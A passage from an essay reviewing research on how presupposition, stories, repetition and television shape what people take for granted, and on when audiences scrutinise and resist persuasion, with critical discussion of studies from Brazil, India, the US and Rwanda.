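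So people do seem to check presupposed content less. But the Ark doesn't matter to most readers, and they rarely miss the mistake if the name is Nixon instead of Moses. Presuppositions probably go unchecked only if they fit reasonably well with what people already think.

The linguists Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri and Viviana Masia, who have studied presupposition in political speeches and advertising, argue that it discourages scrutiny by treating new information as something the audience already knows. In an experiment published in 2017, Masia, Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues recorded brain activity as people processed new information that was either presupposed or asserted. Presupposed information produced a stronger response of a type often seen when people have difficulty fitting words into their context. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that people process presuppositions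 without effort. The recordings can't show whether any of the effort went into judging whether the information was true.

Some sentences convey an assumption through their grammar alone. In 2018, Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman gave people a press release about a real study in which boys and girls had scored equally well in mathematics. When it began by saying that girls "do just as well as boys at math", readers tended to think boys had more natural ability, and when "girls" and "boys" were swapped, they tended to think girls had more. The bias disappeared when the sentence said that girls and boys do equally well. The first version is true, and anyone who writes it is probably trying to counter the stereotype.

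Generic statements raise a similar problem. Flusberg and colleagues point out that a listener may reject the statement "Asian women are bad drivers" and still absorb the assumption that Asian women are a distinct kind of people with a shared nature.

Langton later described a defence she calls blocking. The couple could answer their friend with "What ring?" or "Who said we were having a ring?" This prevents accommodation by bringing the presupposition into the open, where the friend has to defend it or drop it. In Bourdieu's terms, the ring is then no longer doxa, even if the couple still buy one.

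People seldom block a presupposition, partly because doing so is difficult and awkward. The couple have to notice it before the conversation moves on, then interrupt a kind question to argue about something their friend never said. The friend can reply that it was only a question, much as Barthes's editor could say that the picture only showed a soldier saluting. Blocking is harder still for an employee whose manager is speaking. Someone who objects aloud to a television advertisement has no effect on what millions of other viewers take for granted.

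### Stories

In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories persuade people by absorbing them, which they called transportation. A transported reader pictures the events, reacts to them emotionally and pays attention to little else. Thinking of objections would take some of that attention and spoil the story.

Green and Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient on leave from an institution stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall. The story contains no argument about mental health policy, but readers who reported being more absorbed in it were also more likely to hold beliefs that suited it, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. This was generally true whether the story was labelled as fact or as fiction, which gives some support to Langton and West's claim that readers don't keep what they learn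 from fiction separate.

Green and Brock tested whether absorbed readers counter-argue less by asking 69 people to mark anything in a story that seemed false. The more absorbed readers marked fewer passages. Absorption may have made them less critical, but noticing false passages may also have kept other readers from becoming absorbed.

A further experiment with 258 people addressed that problem by changing how absorbed they were. Some received instructions meant to distance them from the story, such as to look for words too hard for a young child. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs matched the story less closely. This is better evidence that absorption affects belief, although people looking for difficult words may also take in less of the plot.

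A 2014 meta-analysis by Tom van Laer and colleagues found that more transported audiences generally have fewer critical thoughts. The other half of Green and Brock's explanation is that having fewer critical thoughts makes people easier to persuade. Consistent with this, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people react against persuasive messages, found that negative thoughts about a message went with less persuasion across 39 results (r = −0.18). But both findings are correlations. People who already disagree with a message think of more objections to it, and would probably have been hard to persuade even if something had distracted them from objecting.

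The measured effect of stories depends on what they are compared with. In one meta-analysis that Flusberg and colleagues cite, stories moved people's beliefs, attitudes and intentions in the expected direction with correlations of 0.17 to 0.19, and their behaviour with a correlation of 0.23 (d of about 0.35 to 0.47 overall). The advantage over other messages is much smaller. A review of health communication found that stories were more persuasive than messages without a story by only r = 0.06, or a d of about 0.12. Another review found that stories changed people's intentions slightly more than statistics did (d = 0.10), but changed their beliefs (d = 0.16) and attitudes (d = 0.11) slightly less.

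This is the main reason to doubt that stories bypass critical evaluation. If transportation lowered readers' resistance as much as the theory suggests, a story should be much more persuasive than a table of figures, especially in changing beliefs. Perhaps stories discourage objections but also provide less evidence, and the two effects offset each other. Stories may also have an advantage because people will read them, or watch them every week on television, when they would never sit through the equivalent argument. Experiments that give everyone a text to read cannot measure that advantage.

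Stories might also persuade for reasons other than transportation. Flusberg and colleagues report that people find stories easier to process than other messages, and that this ease makes stories more persuasive. The same processing fluency that makes repeated statements seem true may therefore help stories persuade.

### Which ways round evaluation do they take?

Each device matches one of the four routes of bypass better than the others, though the matches are not equally well supported.

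| Device | Closest route | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Framing by emphasis | Judged against too few alternatives | Fairly direct: the effect shrinks when people also see an opposing frame |
| Equivalent wording | Content never stated | Mixed: some effects depend on readers noticing the wording and drawing a conclusion from it |
| Metaphor | Judged against too few alternatives | Indirect: readers rarely cite the metaphor, but that doesn't show which solutions they considered |
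| Presupposition | Content never stated | Direct but narrow: people miss more errors in the presupposed part of a sentence, at least about the Ark |
| Story | Stated or shown, but not checked | Suggestive: absorbed readers notice fewer false notes, and the cause is uncertain |

The evidence on framing is hard to interpret because an opposing frame usually contains new facts and arguments as well as an alternative view. People may therefore change their minds because they have learned something. To isolate the effect of alternatives, a researcher could remind people that another view exists without giving any reasons for it.

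None of these devices depends on familiarity, the remaining route, but repeating any of them could add familiarity. A woman might hear fifty people mention "the ring" without hearing any of them say that an engagement requires one. The truth-effect experiments mostly repeated explicit claims, so they don't directly show whether repetition also makes an unstated claim seem truer. It seems likely that it does, since paraphrases work at least as well as exact repetition. An experiment could test this by showing people various sentences that all presuppose the same claim, then asking them to rate how true the claim is.

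## When do people examine and resist what is repeated to them?

How well people can resist repeated content depends partly on whether understanding a sentence already involves believing it. If it does, people have to work to reject every false claim they hear, whereas persuaders have a much harder job if people check claims as they listen. Psychologists still disagree about which is right, but research on election campaigns suggests that audiences resist much of what reaches them.

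### Does understanding involve believing?

René Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then accept or reject it, whereas Baruch Spinoza thought that they accept every idea as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares these theories to two ways of tagging library books. A Cartesian librarian tags nonfiction blue and fiction red, so a book without a tag is one nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian saves effort by tagging only fiction, but then a new novel looks like nonfiction until somebody reads it.

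Both librarians give the same answers if they have time to finish, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people partway through. They told 35 students they would be learning Hopi words and showed them made-up definitions such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most definitions, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded less than a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, students said whether each definition had been true or false.

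| Definition and answer | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True definition, remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False definition, remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| True definition, mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |
| False definition, mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |

Interruptions made students worse at remembering that a definition was false but not that one was true, as Spinoza's theory predicts. Students weren't guessing "true" whenever they forgot a definition, because they called definitions they had never seen "false" more often than "true". But each student saw only two false definitions with an interruption, and the rise from 21% to 33% just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

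Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, found that people also act on claims labelled false. Participants read crime reports in which some statements were labelled this way, then recommended a prison sentence. Some had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits while they read. These distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the statements made it sound worse. Among undistracted readers, the difference was only one year (6.03 compared with 7.03).

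In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the Hopi definitions were a special case. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, so there is little to remember except the definition. But learning that someone does not own a television suggests that the person is unusual, perhaps bookish. They ran a similar experiment with 20 students, using statements about people. Interruptions made the students misremember false statements as true only when knowing the statement was false told them little, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

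In a second experiment, 16 students read statements, such as one saying that a man thinks things turn out for the best, then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised "optimist" in an average of 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false and 698 if they had not yet been told. Students who had not been told therefore responded much like those who disbelieved the statement. But the samples are very small, and knowing that the answer was coming may have encouraged students to wait for it.

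More recent evidence also counts against the strongest form of the Spinozan theory, which holds that belief formation is "initially insensitive to our background beliefs" (Mandelbaum, 2014). In the preregistered study *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not extend to implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start.

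Street and Kingstone (2016) explain the original result differently. They think interrupted people are undecided and guess "true" because most of what people hear is true. In their experiments, the bias disappeared when participants could say they were unsure. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, reply that the evidence for guessing usually comes from studies without a distracting task, although distraction is what prevents rejection according to the Spinozan theory. They add that guessing "true" with almost no evidence is hardly better than being gullible. They also cite the illusory truth effect, which appears even for the sentence "The Earth is a perfect square". But repetition can make that sentence seem slightly less false without making anyone believe it.

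The evidence suggests that people often end up treating a plausible claim as true when they have no stake in it and are thinking about something else, which is how most people read advertisements. Both theories are compatible with this. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people believe everything they understand.

### The case for vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people constantly check whom and what to believe. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers often gain by misleading others, so listeners who believed everything would frequently be worse off for listening. Since people still rely heavily on what others tell them, they must be able to judge fairly well when to trust. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch, mostly unconsciously,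 where everyone is going, and become more alert if someone behaves oddly.

People evaluate what they are told partly by checking whether the source knows the facts and is willing to share them honestly. Children start doing this early. Two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind.

People can also check the content of a remark. To understand it, they bring to mind relevant beliefs, and they may notice that it contradicts one of them. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. This check takes little extra effort because you already needed those beliefs to understand what Lucy said.

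Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that attempts at mass persuasion nearly always fail. Medieval priests despaired of peasants who would not accept Christian teaching, and Mercier says Nazi propaganda could not even make Germans like the Nazis. He thinks people are generally too hard to influence, and more often reject good information than accept bad. When false ideas do spread, it is often because they match people's intuitions, and people may profess the strangest ones without really acting on them. His article *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that the checks people apply to what they are told make them "largely immune to mass persuasion".

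The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from American elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters at their doors. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Rival campaigns cannot have cancelled out each other's effects, because the experiments randomly assigned individual voters to receive contact or not, and opponents didn't know who was in which group. The best estimate for television and online advertising was also zero, though there was less evidence on these.

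Campaigns that contacted voters months before an election did persuade them, according to measurements taken straight away, but the effect faded before election day. The same approach usually stopped working as the election drew near. In one exception, described in a research summary by Kalla and Broockman, the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, concentrating on these voters won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing whom to visit from polls and intuition.

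### What vigilance lets through

A general election is close to the hardest setting for persuasion. Voters know that the campaign wants something from them, they can hear the other side, and most of them can choose a candidate by party label. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where there are no party labels. A concept that has come to seem natural, by contrast, usually has no campaign opposing it.

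The experiments also measured which candidate people chose, not what they took for granted. A leaflet promising lower taxes may win no votes but still reinforce the idea that an election is mainly about taxes. Experiments of this kind could not detect this effect if voters who never received the leaflet had heard the same idea everywhere else.

In Sperber and Mercier's theory, people notice false claims mostly because they conflict with existing beliefs, so vigilance might miss a claim that fits those beliefs. Sperber and colleagues also say that people compare new information only with the few beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it, and spend very little effort on things that don't matter to them. A newspaper item about a film star's diamond contradicts nothing that most readers believe, and few have reason to care whether it is accurate. Readers would find it even harder to check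 an idea that the item implies but never states.

Porot and Mandelbaum reach a similar conclusion from the Spinozan view that rejecting information takes effort. They argue that people therefore mostly do it when they expect someone to attack their beliefs. A committed atheist will listen critically to a sermon, but a couple planning a wedding probably won't read a bridal magazine that way.

Vigilance could even help keep a concept in place once it seems natural. If people already believe that an engagement requires a ring, the suggestion that a ring is optional conflicts with their beliefs, so they examine that suggestion rather than the custom. This would fit the finding that people demand more justification for changing an arrangement than for keeping it.

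Mercier accepts part of this argument, since he says that people go wrong when they check claims against mistaken intuitions. For example, someone with nothing else to go on would readily believe that the earth is flat. He and Barthes still disagree about where mistaken background beliefs come from. Mercier emphasises intuitions that people would have anyway, whereas Barthes thought that films, newspapers and advertisements supplied many of these beliefs. Short experiments with adults cannot settle this, because the participants have already formed their background beliefs.

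A *Book Review* on the website Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation works.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people gradually learn how persuaders operate and how to respond, which they called persuasion knowledge. A shopper may enjoy a compliment from a shop assistant until she realises that he says the same thing to everyone who tries on a coat. She then sees the compliment as a sales technique, and may trust the assistant less. Persuasion knowledge doesn't always lead people to resist, since she may still want the coat.

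People need to suspect a motive and have some attention to spare before they can use what they know about persuasion. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani showed in 2000 that people who were busy dealing with a salesperson were less likely to suspect flattery than people who were only watching, unless the salesperson's motive was obvious. The diamond campaign's magazine advertisements had an obvious motive, but readers had less reason to be suspicious of the items about film stars' jewellery that Ayer supplied to newspapers, because they looked like news.

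Repetition can reveal the motive behind a message. Koch and Zerback, in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, showed people German election slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made the slogan more credible, but only among people who already knew something about its topic. Its credibility also seemed to rise at first and then fall as it appeared more often.

In 2013, the same two researchers reported a clearer backfire from repeating a statement within a single persuasive text. With frequent repetition, readers more often felt that someone was trying to persuade them. This made them resist and trust the speaker less, and the statement lost credibility. In most experiments on the illusory truth effect, by contrast, nobody seems to be promoting the statements.

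Repetition doesn't always harm the speaker. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports, from four preregistered experiments, that a source gains credibility when its statements are repeated. Repetition may be more likely to harm the speaker when it occurs within one text, where it is conspicuous, while people who encounter a claim again elsewhere may notice only that it sounds familiar. If so, a campaign would do best to spread its message over many occasions and sources, which fits Barthes's remark about litanies. Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, points out that in most research on media effects, people see a message only once.

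Repetition made claims about invented brands seem truer even when the claims were labeled as advertising, so an obvious motive to persuade may not be enough to make people resist.

### Can people learn to resist?

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could be inoculated against persuasion. Reading a weak argument against something they believed, together with a rebuttal, would better prepare them for a stronger attack.

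McGuire studied what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Almost everyone he studied agreed with them and had never heard anyone disagree, but agreement fell sharply when people read an essay attacking them. Reading arguments for a truism beforehand gave little protection against the attack, while reading an opposing argument along with its rebuttal gave much more. A truism is about as close as these experiments come to a naturalised concept. The results suggest that a belief can be nearly universal because nobody challenges it, rather than because people can defend it well.

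A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43). Researchers now mostly teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of preparing them for a particular argument. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. When they showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers who answered a test question within a day were about five percentage points better at identifying the technique. The gain is small, but the videos can reach millions of people.

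Inoculation, which teaches people to resist misinformation before they encounter it, becomes less effective over time. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the benefits of games disappeared faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped the protection last longer.

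Researchers have also debated whether training makes people better at evaluating information or just more suspicious of all of it. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of two inoculation games in 2023 and found that players had mainly become more likely to call any news false, including true news. But a 2025 analysis that pooled 33 inoculation experiments found that people did get better at telling reliable information from unreliable.

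Media-literacy training, which teaches people how to judge news and its sources, has had similar results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and colleagues covered 49 experiments with 81,155 people. Training reduced belief in misinformation (d = 0.27) and improved people's ability to distinguish it from accurate information (d = 0.76). In a large 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between Americans' accuracy ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%, and a smaller effect remained some weeks later. The tips also helped highly educated people in India, but had no measurable effect in a mostly rural sample there.

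Warning people appears to help less than training them. General warnings did little to reduce the illusory truth effect, and warnings about a biased AI writing assistant have also failed to protect its users.

Nearly all this training concerns misinformation, which people can recognise by a false claim or a manipulative technique, but an accurate article about a celebrity wedding contains neither. The lesson about false dichotomies comes closest to helping with naturalised concepts, because it teaches people to look for missing options. However, it teaches this with explicit statements, such as "either you are with us or you are against us". Someone who asks only which ring to buy leaves out the option of not buying one, without stating that there are no other options.

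### When scrutiny begins

When a jeweller tells a couple to spend three months' pay on a ring, they have almost every reason to be careful. The claim is explicit, a lot of their own money is at stake, the jeweller profits if they believe him, and they can take their time and ask other people. Many couples probably do question the advice, or at least try to spend less.

The couple have far fewer reasons to question the idea that there will be a ring at all. They have met it mostly through friends, relatives and films, none of which seemed to be selling anything. It agrees with what they already think, and nobody has asked them to accept it. Familiarity may help the idea seem right, but having no occasion to judge it could matter more. Judging a claim when first reading it and questioning a presupposition aloud can both help, but people first have to notice that there is something to question.

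People seem most likely to notice an assumption when somebody proposes or lives by an alternative. A couple whose friends marry happily without a ring may start to wonder why they need one. They may also decide that their friends are odd, because the alternative conflicts with their beliefs. How people respond probably depends largely on whether they trust the person who raises the doubt. The truisms McGuire studied quickly lost support once people read arguments against them, so people may give up a concept that seems natural more readily than its popularity suggests, if they hear the case against it.

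## Has repeated content changed what whole populations take for granted?

Television networks can show people the same kind of message every evening for twenty years, which no laboratory can do. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to find out how this affects audiences. Their studies cover far more people and far longer periods than experiments do. But people choose what to watch, so it is hard to know what they would have thought or done without those messages.

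### The television answer

The communication scholar George Gerbner thought researchers should study the patterns that recur in nearly all television programmes, whatever the plot, rather than look for the effect of a single programme or campaign. His cultivation theory predicts that the more television people watch, the more they will think the real world resembles the world shown on television.

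The early studies dealt with violence, which is far more common on television than in most people's lives. Gerbner's team asked Americans whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to say one in ten, which the team called the television answer. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, researchers have since studied beliefs about sex roles, ageing, science, religion and many other topics, and have repeated the work in more than a dozen countries.

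In 1980 Gerbner and his colleagues added the idea that heavy viewers from different backgrounds think more alike than light viewers from those backgrounds do, which they called mainstreaming. They later reported that American liberals and conservatives disagreed less about issues such as abortion if they watched a lot of television. Mainstreaming is closer to naturalisation than the original prediction was, because people can more easily take an idea for granted if everyone they meet shares it. But people can converge on an opinion while knowing that other opinions exist.

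In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined 3,842 results from 406 samples, collected over five decades. The average correlation between watching television and holding the beliefs it was expected to encourage was 0.107, or a Cohen's d of about 0.2. If half of a population watches a lot of television and half holds some belief, a correlation of this size would mean that about 55% of heavy viewers hold the belief, compared with 45% of light viewers.

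Gerbner argued that small differences can matter, just as a drop of a few degrees in the average temperature can bring on an ice age. He also noted that light viewers watch some television too and live among people who watch more, so comparing them with heavy viewers may understate television's effect on everyone. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If television had changed everyone equally, the correlation between viewing and beliefs would be zero, as it would be if television had no effect.

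The most damaging objection is that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways. They tend to be older, poorer and less educated, and people who live in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reasons both to fear crime and to stay at home watching television. Gerbner's team had usually controlled for such differences one at a time. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same national surveys in 1980 and controlled for several at once, the relationship almost disappeared. He also found that people who never watched television were often more fearful than people who watched a little. Gerbner's team replied that an average near zero can hide real effects in particular groups, as mainstreaming predicts. That is true, but this defence makes the theory harder to refute, because a correlation in almost any group can then count as support.

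Averaging hundreds of correlations doesn't solve this problem if most of them share it. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found that the correlation had stayed much the same for decades, despite enormous changes in television, which they take as evidence of a lasting influence. But it would also have stayed the same if a certain kind of person had always watched more. Total viewing was more closely related to people's beliefs than viewing of particular genres was, as Gerbner would have expected, but it may also be more closely related to their circumstances, such as whether they have a job. The correlations were also larger in small samples, as with the illusory truth effect, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

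The same three researchers later studied social media, where people no longer all see the same programmes. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.123 across 66 samples. The correlation was higher when studies measured exposure to specific content instead of time spent on social media in general. That makes sense, because two people who spend an hour a day on the same app may see almost none of the same content.

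### Small families in Brazilian soap operas

Economists have tried to get round Hirsch's objection by studying places where a channel or programme arrived at different times. If people's behaviour changes in an area after the signal arrives, but not in similar areas still waiting for it, the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of people who like television.

The best known of these studies is about Brazil, where births per woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of limiting births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for part of that time. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. A typical soap opera, or novela, had between 60 and 80 million viewers, and one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas that Globo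 showed at peak times between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, partly because governments gave out broadcasting licences as political favours. La Ferrara and colleagues used census data on 3,475 areas to compare births before and after the signal arrived. It reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in any given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, about the same effect as two more years of schooling. It made no significant difference to women under 25, but reduced births by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44, so women were apparently stopping having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was stronger in poorer and less educated households.

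Births did not start to fall in an area until Globo had arrived, and its arrival in neighbouring areas made no difference. These findings make it less likely that Globo expanded into places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues kept the same main conclusions in the version they published in 2012.

It is harder to show that the novelas, rather than television in general, lowered births. La Ferrara and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas. A rival network that relied on imported Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births. Births also fell more after years in which the novelas showed people rising in society, especially among women close in age to the heroines. The names are convincing evidence that people were paying attention,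 but naming a baby after a character is a much smaller step than having fewer babies.

A 6% effect means that most of the fall in Brazilian births had other causes. The study measured whether women could receive Globo, not whether they watched it, and the census data didn't cover attitudes. Women may have come to want fewer children, or they may have already wanted fewer and felt freer to stop having children once they saw admired characters with small families.

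### Cable television in Indian villages

In 2009 the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster published a study of attitudes in 180 Indian villages, based on a survey of 2,700 households repeated each year from 2001 to 2003. During that time, 21 of the villages got cable television. NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a summary of an early version, reports that women in these 21 villages gained autonomy, thought wife beating acceptable in fewer situations and became less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Jensen and Oster suggested that viewers copy the lives they see on television, even though no programme tells them to.

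In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's results, but their reanalysis makes the study much less impressive. The survey asked women whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she cooks badly or neglects the children. Cable reduced the number of yes answers by an average of 0.16. But Jensen and Oster had misdescribed the question that contributed most to the statistical strength of this result. They said it was about a wife whose family failed to provide money or jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused the household's money. Without that question, the reduction was 0.11 and only marginally significant.

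Cable had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation. This is probably the most important result for naturalisation. A woman who used to accept beating in four situations and now accepts it in three still takes for granted that some situations justify it. She resembles Hall's striker, who still accepts that the country needs restraint.

The effect was also close to zero among women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample, perhaps partly because they watched less television. Among women in cable villages who had no television at home, 38% of those without education watched at least once a week, compared with 58% of those with some education. In Brazil, by contrast, less educated households responded most.

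Iversen and Palmer-Jones have two broader doubts. The changes appeared in the same year as cable, which is remarkably quick for attitudes that scholars usually regard as deeply rooted, so something else may have been changing at the same time. Also, only 21 villages gained cable, so the study had little chance of detecting effects of a realistic size, which makes any significant result more likely to be a fluke. Women may also have learned from television which answers educated visitors approve of. The survey did not record which programmes anyone watched.

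### A reality show about teenage mothers

The MTV series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in 2009, follows American teenagers through late pregnancy and their first months with a baby. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimate that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% in its first 18 months, which would be 24% of the total decline in that period.

They couldn't just compare areas with many and few viewers of the show, because teenagers' interest in it might depend on how common pregnancy was around them. Instead, they predicted the show's viewership in each area from how popular MTV had been there before the show existed. If the show had an effect, births should have fallen faster after 2009 in areas where MTV was already popular.

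This works only if births in the two kinds of area would otherwise have followed parallel trends. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that they would not have, and showed that the same method can find an "effect" in a period before the show began. Kearney and Levine (2016) replied in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* that the trends were parallel from 2005 until the show began, and that one spurious effect in an earlier period doesn't explain the sudden break in 2009. They added that their result held in nearly all the alternative analyses their critics had tried, and that the critics had reproduced every figure in the original paper.

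Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, used the dispute to examine the method. They argue that parallel trends before an event are encouraging but neither necessary nor sufficient, since two areas that had moved together might have diverged anyway. They therefore want researchers to explain why the areas differed initially, and why whatever caused that difference would not also affect the trend.

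Researchers can even disagree about what "parallel" means. In one of Kahn-Lang and Lang's examples, the share of people with some outcome rises from 80% to 82% in the comparison group, while the other group starts at 50%. If both groups should gain the same number of percentage points, we would expect the second group to reach 52%. But a tenth of the people without the outcome in the comparison group acquired it, and if the same happened in the second group, we would expect it to reach 55%. An estimated effect of a few per cent can depend on such choices, so the 4.3% estimate is plausible but far from secure.

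A survey of 185 high-school students makes the result more puzzling. Pacific Standard's *Reality Shows ’16 and Pregnant’ and ‘Teen Mom’ Teach Teen Viewers Nothing* reports that heavy viewers of these shows had a rosier view of teenage motherhood than other students did. They may have already had that view and watched because of it, a weakness the survey shares with most cultivation research. A small group of devoted fans also may not resemble the wider audience.

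If the show did reduce births, it probably did so partly by making teenagers think. Kearney and Levine found that internet searches and tweets about contraception and abortion increased, and someone who looks up how to get the pill after watching a programme is not bypassing deliberate evaluation.

### What Rwandans thought, and what they thought one should do

None of these studies could control who watched what, but Elizabeth Levy Paluck was able to assign radio programmes to communities in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the genocide of 1994. Ten years after the genocide, an organisation called LaBenevolencija launched *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two communities whose conflict resembles that between Hutus and Tutsis. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear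 *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. About 40 adults in each community met every month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes at each meeting.

Paluck then measured what people believed about violence and trauma and, separately, what they thought the social norms were, meaning how people behave or ought to behave. In the table, a positive number means that *New Dawn* moved answers in the direction its makers wanted. An effect of 0.28, for example, would lower the chance of someone telling their children to marry within the group from 50% to about 40%.

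| What listeners judged | Paluck's category | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| I don't tell my children to marry only within our group | Norm | 0.28 | 0.01 |
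| It is not naive to trust | Norm | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| There is no mistrust in my community | Norm | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| People who disagree should speak up | Norm | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The beliefs barely moved, and one moved the wrong way, while four of the five norms shifted as intended. Behaviour also changed. At the end of the year, each community received a stereo and a set of tapes to share. In the health communities, someone usually proposed that the local authorities should look after the stereo and tapes, and everyone agreed. Observers recorded only one dissenting opinion across all six of these discussions, compared with seven in the *New Dawn* communities.

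Some beliefs had little room to improve, because listeners in both groups already agreed strongly. But they were divided over whether mass violence comes suddenly, and the programme didn't change that either. Wise characters in the drama explained that violence builds up gradually, but many listeners disagreed from experience. One said of the genocide that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain". This looks like epistemic vigilance. Listeners were more receptive to the drama's norms, which it mostly conveyed through what characters did, such as a young couple from opposite sides starting a peace movement. That fits the idea that people check stated claims more than unstated ones, although the two kinds of message also had different subjects. Transportation into the story can't explain the difference by itself, since listeners to the health drama were just as absorbed.

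Paluck concludes that the programme changed what people saw as the norm without changing their personal beliefs. But most of the "norm" statements are about what the listener does or thinks people should do, which could reasonably be called personal convictions. Responses to the statement that most clearly describes other people, about mistrust in the community, did not change significantly. Most of the "belief" statements are claims about how violence and trauma work. The programme may therefore have changed people's rules of conduct more than their theories of violence and trauma, which is slightly different from Paluck's conclusion. The results also need repeating, because the study covered only 12 communities and used one question for each topic.

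Paluck has better evidence that listeners became more willing to speak openly. In private interviews, people in both groups said there was mistrust in their community. When they discussed it in front of their neighbours, 39% of the health groups' comments flatly denied it, compared with 7% of the *New Dawn* groups' comments. James Scott would call the denials a public performance. The programme seems to have made people less afraid to say what they already thought.

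Listening together may have been essential, because it let people see how their neighbours reacted. Paluck didn't test this, but the political scientist Eric Arias did in an experiment published in 2019, using a radio drama against domestic violence in a Mexican town. People who heard it privately hardly changed their views, while people who knew that others were hearing it became less accepting of violence. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco got a different result in an experiment with an MTV drama about HIV in Nigeria. The drama improved viewers' knowledge and attitudes, but telling some of them what their peers thought had no significant additional effect. Perceived norms probably matter most when people fear their neighbours' disapproval, as they would over a mixed marriage but perhaps not over a blood test for HIV.

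So people may sometimes change their view of what others accept before they change their own convictions, but these experiments don't show that conviction follows. Paluck measured everything at the end of one year and could not tell whether changed norms had led to changed behaviour or the reverse. If conviction doesn't follow, people may keep up a custom that few of them care about, and their children may then grow up taking it for granted. This may have happened with the diamond ring, but a study lasting a year or two is too short to observe it.

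### Common, accepted or beyond question

Births, approval of beatings and willingness to disagree in public can show how common or acceptable something is. None of these studies tested whether people could imagine an alternative, or whether they explained an arrangement by its inherent nature. A Brazilian woman who stopped at two children may have weighed the cost of a third very carefully, rather than taking a small family for granted.

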